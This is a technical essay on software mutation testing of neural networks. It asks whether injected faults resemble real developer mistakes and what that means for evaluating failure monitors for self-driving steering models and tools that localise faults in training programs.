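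Badly trained mutants resemble early versions of a network, and Stocco and colleagues describe them as simulating a model that has not yet been trained adequately. Many of the mutants' failures probably happen in ordinary bends that the unmutated DAVE-2 handles easily. The rare failures of a good model are the ones that training did not remove, and they may be harder to foresee. A high score on mutants is therefore better evidence for using a monitor during development, when models often fail, than for using it in a finished car.

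### Controls for a future evaluation

The most useful control would be to count alarms while the mutants are driving safely. Terrosi and colleagues already do the equivalent by treating any alert more than two seconds before a crash as a false alarm, even when a bad version of the network is driving. For DAVE-2 mutants, researchers could count these alarms in existing recordings, excluding the last several seconds before each failure because an alarm there may be early and correct.

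They could also plot the alarm rate against the time remaining until the failure. The figures below are invented.

| Time before the failure | Alarm rate, monitor A | Alarm rate, monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 96% | 96% |
| 3 s | 95% | 88% |
| 10 s | 95% | 22% |
| 20 s | 94% | 6% |

Monitor A recognises mutants, while monitor B predicts failures. The published evaluations stop at three seconds, where the two look much alike.

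The checksum monitor would make a good baseline. If it scores higher than every serious monitor, the benchmark is rewarding monitors for recognizing damaged models. Adding mutants that complete their laps would lower its score, as would counting alarms during safe driving against it. Researchers should also set each monitor's threshold a second time, using safe laps by a model with the same fault as the mutant. If a monitor still predicts failures with the new threshold, it does not depend on a healthy reference. For ensembles, researchers should similarly compare healthy members with members trained with the mutant's fault.

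Tests in which the monitor can intervene would measure its practical value more directly. Ferreira and colleagues recommend running the same scenarios with and without the monitor, and describe three measures for comparing the outcomes. Roughly, *safety gain* is the danger that the monitor removes, *residual hazard* is the danger that remains, and *availability loss* is the useful driving that the monitor prevents. The checksum monitor would stop every mutant before it moved off, so it would achieve the greatest possible safety gain but would also prevent all the driving.

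Researchers could test whether a score holds for better models by making the same fault progressively milder, for example by reducing the share of weights that an operator changes, and measuring recall at each strength. Mild mutants rarely fail, so this would take many more laps in the simulator. If recall falls as the mutants improve, the average recall over all mutants will overstate the monitor's recall on a model that rarely leaves the road.

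## Whether injected faults resemble real ones

Better controls would show whether a monitor predicts the failures of mutants. Developers also need to know whether it would predict failures caused by their own mistakes, and that depends on how closely mutants resemble models with real faults.

Injected faults can resemble real ones in three ways. The mutation operator may copy a mistake that developers make, such as stopping training too early. The mutant may fail on the same inputs as a model with a real fault, regardless of what caused either fault. Or the last seconds before the car leaves the road may look the same to a monitor, whether it uses camera images, steering commands or the network's internal activity.

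DeepCrime's designers based its mutation operators on reported faults so that its mutants would copy real mistakes. In December 2025, Ahmed and colleagues published measurements of how far the same inputs expose both mutants and real faults. A monitor evaluation depends most on what happens before a failure, and this can differ between a mutant and a real fault even if the mutant copies a real mistake or the same inputs expose both.

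### Evidence from ordinary software

There is good evidence that, in conventional programs, tests that expose mutants also expose real faults. Ahmed and colleagues cite three studies. Just and colleagues (2014) found that in several Java projects, a test set's mutation score correlated significantly with its ability to detect real faults. Petrović and colleagues (2021) showed at Google that tests written to kill mutants also detect bugs in production systems. Laurent and colleagues (2022) used Defects4J 2.0, an enlarged collection of real Java bugs, and still found high rates of coupling between mutants and real faults.

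This works even though most mutants do not look like real mistakes. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026) mention in *TensorMutation* their earlier finding that even chains of hand-designed mutations fail to reproduce most real faults in conventional programs. But a test that kills a mutant can also expose a mistake that no mutation operator reproduces. In the speed-limit example, the test with a wet road in daylight kills the `wet or dark` mutant, and it would also expose the mistake of a programmer who forgot about darkness and wrote only `if wet`.

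A one-line change to a neural network's training program can alter every weight, so nobody can tell from the change which inputs the network will get wrong. Researchers have to train the faulty model and compare it with the mutants, which requires real faults they can reproduce.

### The shortage of real faults

Reproducible real faults are rare. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Morovati and colleagues (2023) could reproduce only 3.48% of the GitHub issues and 2.93% of the Stack Overflow posts about deep learning faults. Even in published collections, Jahangirova and colleagues (2024) could reproduce only about half of the faults (52% according to the 2025 study, 54% according to *TensorMutation*).

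Ahmed and colleagues started their own comparison with seven collections of faults, rejected three, and kept 86 of the 221 faults in the other four. Three of these, DeepFD, DeepLocalize and defect4ML, contain faulty training programs with their corrections. The fourth, CleanML, contains faulty data sets with several ways of cleaning them but no definitive correct version, so for each fault the researchers tried all the relevant cleaning methods and treated the one that gave the best model as the correction.

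The number of faults that count as reproducible depends on the standard. Ahmed and colleagues kept 25 of DeepFD's 58 faults, whereas Kim and colleagues applied stricter checks and kept only nine of them. The 25 include a flower classifier whose faulty and corrected versions both had perfect accuracy.

The 86 faults also probably come from fewer than 86 programs. Seven of the 18 DeepLocalize faults match a DeepFD fault in identification number, training set, number of training examples and number of layers. Many of the programs are small, and three have only 13 training examples. Kim and colleagues describe most of the real faults collected so far as rather simplistic, often from toy programs.

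### Two measures of overlap

Both measures that Ahmed and colleagues used start from killing probabilities, the share of repeated trainings in which the original handles an input correctly and the damaged model does not. They calculated them for real faults as well as for mutants, with the corrected program as the original. Let $p_M(x)$ be the killing probability of input $x$ for the mutant and $p_F(x)$ the one for the real fault. *Coupling strength* is

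$$CS = \frac{\sum_x \min\big(p_M(x),\, p_F(x)\big)}{\sum_x p_M(x)},$$

and *behavioural similarity* is

$$BS = \frac{\sum_x \min\big(p_M(x),\, p_F(x)\big)}{\sum_x \max\big(p_M(x),\, p_F(x)\big)}.$$

Both range from 0 to 1. The table works through an invented example with three inputs.

| Input | Mutant | Real fault | Smaller value | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
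| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Sum | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

Coupling strength is 1.0/1.4, or 0.71, and behavioural similarity is 1.0/2.8, or 0.36. The difference comes largely from input C, which always exposes the real fault and never the mutant. C does not affect coupling strength, which measures only whether the inputs that expose the mutant also expose the real fault. That is enough for grading a test set, but for evaluating a monitor, the mutant must represent all the failures that the real fault would cause, so behavioural similarity is more relevant.

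Behavioural similarity can never exceed coupling strength, because the sum of the larger values is at least as big as the mutant's sum. The general trend Ahmed and colleagues report, that coupling strength was higher, therefore follows from the formulas.

Behavioural similarity also cannot exceed the smaller of the two models' summed killing probabilities divided by the larger, which is 1.4/2.4, or 0.58, in this example. If a mutant's killing probabilities add up to a fifth of the real fault's, the similarity is at most 0.2, even if every input that exposes the mutant also exposes the real fault. A low value can therefore mean that the mutant fails on different inputs from the real fault, or only that its fault is milder.

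### DeepCrime against DeepMutation++

For each of the 86 faults, Ahmed and colleagues trained the corrected program and the faulty program five times each. They then mutated the corrected program with DeepCrime, which retrains the network, and with DeepMutation++, which alters the trained network. DeepCrime produced a median of 153 mutants per fault. DeepMutation++ produced a median of 30 when they applied its default settings repeatedly, and 16 when they raised the share of altered weights or neurons in steps from 1% to 100%.

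Ahmed and colleagues compared every mutant of a program with that program's real fault, regardless of which operator had produced the mutant. For example, a mutant with a different batch size might be compared with a program whose developer had chosen the wrong activation function. The results therefore show how well an arbitrary mutant stands in for a real fault. Ahmed and colleagues leave to future work whether a mutant that copies the developer's mistake would resemble the real fault more closely.

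For each fault, the researchers took the median score of each group of mutants. The table shows how often the pre-training mutants had the highest median of the three groups.

| Collection | Faults | Pre-training led on coupling strength | Pre-training led on behavioural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanML | 19 | 15 (79%) | 14 (74%) |
| DeepFD | 25 | 15 (60%) | 20 (80%) |
| DeepLocalize | 18 | 8 (44%) | 13 (72%) |
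| defect4ML | 24 | 18 (75%) | 17 (71%) |
| All | 86 | 56 (65%) | 64 (74%) |

Ahmed and colleagues counted every tie as a win for pre-training because DeepCrime more often produced a few mutants with exceptionally high scores, which a median does not reflect. They used the same argument to explain most of the faults on which DeepMutation++ led. But DeepCrime produced five to ten times as many mutants per fault, so its best mutants would probably score higher even if the two tools were equally good.

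The rule for ties probably matters little. The study identifies seven faults with scores at or near zero, usually because nearly all the mutants were as accurate as the corrected program. Even if all seven were ties that went to pre-training, leaving them out would reduce pre-training's share only to 62% for coupling strength and 72% for behavioural similarity.

A separate statistical test, which ranks the differences between the tools by size and does not use the tie-breaking rule, also favours pre-training. Against the default settings of DeepMutation++, about 88% of the total rank weight favoured pre-training on coupling strength and 92% on behavioural similarity. Against the more aggressive settings, the figures were 73% and 81%. All four differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the collections overlap, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-values suggest.

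### How similar the mutants were

Pre-training mutants were more similar to real faults than post-training mutants were, but still not very similar. Ahmed and colleagues calculated each operator's median behavioural similarity across faults. For pre-training operators, it ranged from about 0.15 for changed initial weights to 0.25 for a changed dropout rate. The best post-training operator, sign inversion, reached 0.17 or 0.18 depending on its settings. The operators that remove, add or duplicate whole layers scored lowest.

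Part of the gap between these values and 1 comes from having only five trainings. Suppose each of many inputs exposes a real fault with probability 0.4 in any one training. Comparing two batches of five trainings of the same faulty program would then give a similarity of only about 0.54. With a probability of 0.1, it would be about 0.21. Using twenty trainings per batch would raise the first figure to about 0.73. Comparing real faults with themselves in this way would show how far the mutants fall short of the attainable similarity.

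The difference in severity probably lowers the scores as well. DeepCrime searches for mild mutants, whereas many of the real faults are drastic. In the subset that Kim and colleagues studied, two classifiers had an accuracy of 10% with the fault and more than 90% after the fix.

Coupling strength has the opposite problem, because a drastic real fault makes it high even for an unrelated mutant. If a real fault always causes failures on the same half of the inputs, and a mutant fails on an unrelated set of inputs, about half of the mutant's failing inputs will still expose the real fault, giving a coupling strength of about 0.5. Most pre-training operators had medians above 0.5, and the best reached about 0.6. Without a comparison with chance for each fault, one cannot tell how much of this coupling reflects a shared weakness.

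Removing the validation set ranked among the top three operators for coupling strength, although it should change a network only if the program uses the validation results. In *TensorMutation*, Ahmed and colleagues excluded this operator because it had left the trained parameters unchanged in 13 of the 17 programs to which it applied. Some of its apparent coupling in the 2025 study may therefore be due to ordinary variation between training runs, because healthy networks occasionally get difficult inputs wrong and a model with a real fault probably gets the same inputs wrong.

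### Data faults and steering models

Mutants resembled data faults less than program faults. CleanML contains missing values, outliers, duplicates and inconsistent entries in tables about subjects such as restaurants or flats to rent. For these faults, behavioural similarity stayed below 0.4 for every group of mutants, and pre-training mutants outperformed the others by less than they did for program faults. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that existing operators do not imitate such faults well and call for better operators.

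These are not the data faults that matter most for driving. Developers interviewed for DeepCrime commonly complained of too little data and wrong labels. None of the 86 faults is listed as a shortage of data, and only one involves wrong labels. The program with that fault had such unbalanced classes that the original model, the faulty model and the mutants all had the same accuracy, so it provides no evidence on whether injected label faults resemble real ones.

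The study also excludes faults that irrecoverably crash the program, which is reasonable because they leave no model to evaluate. A more serious gap is that it excludes regression models, which output a number on a continuous scale, as every steering model does. Of the 86 faults, the three closest to driving are in models that classify traffic signs. Ahmed and colleagues point out that one could extend the measures to regression by setting a tolerance for errors, as DeepCrime does. For a steering model, the result would then depend on that tolerance and would still describe separate images rather than a drive.

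Many of the collected faults come from Stack Overflow posts and GitHub issues, which people usually write after noticing that something is wrong. A finished car with a monitor is more likely to contain faults that its developers missed in testing. These should be milder or appear only in rare situations. A mutant that resembles the collected faults may therefore be too obviously broken to represent a fault in such a car, and a mild mutant with a low similarity score may represent one better.

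### Attempts to make better mutants

Two projects from 2026 tried to improve the mutants. In *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation*, Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues looked for settings of DeepCrime's operators that often produce mutants that are both hard to detect and similar to real faults. They grouped the settings into 123 families, such as deleting 5% to 15% of the training data. Using 62 real faults, they kept the 51 families in which at least a quarter of the mutants scored above the median on both qualities, then tested the selection on the 24 faults of defect4ML.

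The selection more than halved the number of mutants. The number that scored high on both qualities fell from about 1,090 to about 580, while a random selection of the same size would have kept about 485. The medians of both qualities stayed almost the same. The selection therefore does more to save computing time than to make the mutants realistic.

Applied to the 18 driving mutants listed for the ThirdEye study, the selection would keep only seven:

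| Operator | Listed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Changed activation function | 8 | 2 |
| Changed dropout rate | 4 | 3 |
| Added weight regularisation | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong labels | 2 | 2 |
| Changed loss function | 1 | 0 |

This does not show that the other 11 are unrealistic, because the selection also drops settings whose mutants are too easy to detect, and all the real faults it is based on come from classifiers. But it does not support the assumption that every mutant from a tool inspired by real faults will behave like a real fault.

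*TensorMutation* tries to predict how retraining with a given fault would change a network's weights, so that researchers can make the change directly in the trained network. To collect examples, Ahmed and colleagues trained 71 small classifiers, along with mutants of them made with 11 of DeepCrime's operators, which gave 25,252 pairs of an original and a mutant. Both members of a pair started from the same random seed, so each weight in the mutant corresponded to the same weight in the original.

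They used most of these pairs to train a second network that treats a classifier as a graph, with neurons as nodes and connections as edges. It receives the trained classifier and the requested fault, for example a specific lower learning rate, and predicts a change for every weight and bias. If $\theta$ stands for all the parameters of the original and $\widehat{\Delta\theta}$ for the predicted changes, the mutant's parameters are

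$$\hat\theta = \theta + \widehat{\Delta\theta}.$$

The second network was trained to match the real mutant's outputs on up to 512 inputs and to change the weights in the same direction. Once trained, it can produce mutants of a new classifier without retraining that classifier.

On 12 programs with real faults, these mutants had the highest median behavioural similarity. Their lead over DeepMutation++ was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but their leads over DeepCrime and over a control were not. The control kept the size of the predicted changes but randomized their direction.

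The control is the kind of baseline the 2025 study lacks, and its result is not encouraging. If random changes of the right size resemble real faults nearly as well as the learned changes do, much of the measured resemblance may come from causing about the right amount of damage. But twelve programs are too few to rule out a real advantage for the learned changes.

TensorMutation would also need considerable work before anyone could use it for driving. It handles only fully connected classifiers, while DAVE-2 relies largely on convolutional layers, which apply the same weights across the whole image. It also omits all the operators that alter training data.

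### The seconds before a failure

A mutant may look different to a monitor from a model with a real fault, even if both fail on exactly the same images. In the three-neuron example, neuron 1 still responds to right-hand bends, but the mutation sets its outgoing weight to zero, so the car goes straight on in a right-hand bend. A model whose developer had no images of right-hand bends also goes straight on and fails on the same images, but its neuron 1 never learned to respond to those bends.

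The two failures differ inside the networks. In the bend, the mutant's neuron 1 still outputs 2, as in the healthy model, but the output has no effect. In the badly trained model, neuron 1 outputs 0. A monitor that checks neuron activity might therefore miss the mutant's failure and predict the real one. A monitor that examines only the camera images would perform the same in both cases because it would receive the same images.

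Which parts of a mutant's behavior must be realistic depends on the monitor. For SelfOracle, the car has to take a realistic path off the road, because the path determines the images. For ThirdEye, the influence of each pixel on the steering has to be realistic too. For MarMot, the steering has to react realistically to altered images. A set of mutants might be realistic enough to test one of these monitors but not another, and comparing the monitors would then be misleading even if each score were accurate.

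Behavioural similarity cannot reveal this problem, because it distinguishes inputs only by whether the model answers them correctly. The monitor evaluations of 2022 and 2024 cannot reveal it either, because they include failures of mutants and failures in bad weather, but no failures of a model containing a real developer mistake.

A direct test could start with one real fault. NVIDIA's team documented that training without the shifted and rotated images makes a car leave the road. Researchers could train DAVE-2 this way, record its failures in sunshine, and choose mutants that leave the same track at similar places. They could then compare a monitor's scores at one, two, three and more seconds before each failure. If the scores rise in the same way for both, the mutants are a reasonable substitute for that fault when evaluating that monitor.

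### Whether mutants and real faults rank tools alike

Researchers could also ask whether the same tools perform best on mutants and on real faults. Kim and colleagues' study of fault localisation and repair allows this comparison, though for tools that examine training programs and not for driving monitors.

A fault localisation tool identifies the types of fault in a faulty training program. Kim and colleagues tested five tools on 13 DeepCrime mutants and nine real faults. Neuralint checks the program against 23 fixed rules, DeepDiagnosis looks for symptoms during training, and UMLAUT does some of both. DeepFD uses classifiers trained on injected faults. The researchers also gave each program to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, and asked it to list the faults.

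They scored each tool with F3, the same measure as in the monitor studies. They first counted only the faults in the known correction. Then they searched for other corrections that worked at least as well and compared each answer with the closest one.

| Tool | Mutants, known correction | Real faults, known correction | Mutants, any correction | Real faults, any correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
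| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| DeepFD | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Neuralint | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| UMLAUT | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

Scored against the known corrections, DeepFD ranked fourth on mutants but second on real faults. Judged on mutants alone, it would have seemed slightly worse than Neuralint and UMLAUT, but it scored more than three times as high as either on real faults. When any working correction counted, the tools ranked in the same order on mutants and real faults, except for a tie for last place on real faults.

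With any correction allowed, every tool scored lower on real faults than on mutants. GPT-4 lost about 15% of its score, DeepFD 23%, and UMLAUT about 70%. Scores on mutants therefore predicted the ranking of these tools fairly well, but were a poor guide to how useful the tools would be.

The mutants and the real faults differ in more than realism, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect. The mutants come from three programs that classify digits, photographs and news articles, while the real faults come from unrelated Stack Overflow posts. Each mutant has one fault, and the real programs have 2.67 on average. There are also only nine real faults, so a tool's average score rises by 0.11 if it identifies one of them perfectly instead of missing it completely.

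The repair results show a larger discrepancy. A repair tool changes a program's settings, such as its loss function or learning rate, to improve the model. One of the baselines was a random search that could run for up to 20 times as long as the faulty model took to train. Kim and colleagues summarise the tools' performance only across all 30 faults, but their results for individual faults allow a comparison between the groups.

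| Better average result | Mutants | Real faults |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20 | 4 |
| Random search | 1 | 3 |
| Equal after rounding | 0 | 2 |

On mutants, GPT-4 looks far superior to random search. On real faults, it has hardly any lead.

The evidence for GPT-4 is weaker than the number of mutants suggests. All 21 come from four original programs, and GPT-4's repairs reached the same average result for every mutant of the same program. For example, accuracy was 81% for all seven mutants of the news classifier. This is probably because the researchers asked GPT-4 for suitable settings without describing the fault, so it could recommend much the same settings each time. The 21 mutants are therefore closer to four independent cases than to 21. Driving mutants that all come from one DAVE-2 model could mislead in a similar way, because a monitor that happens to suit that model may do well on all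 of them.
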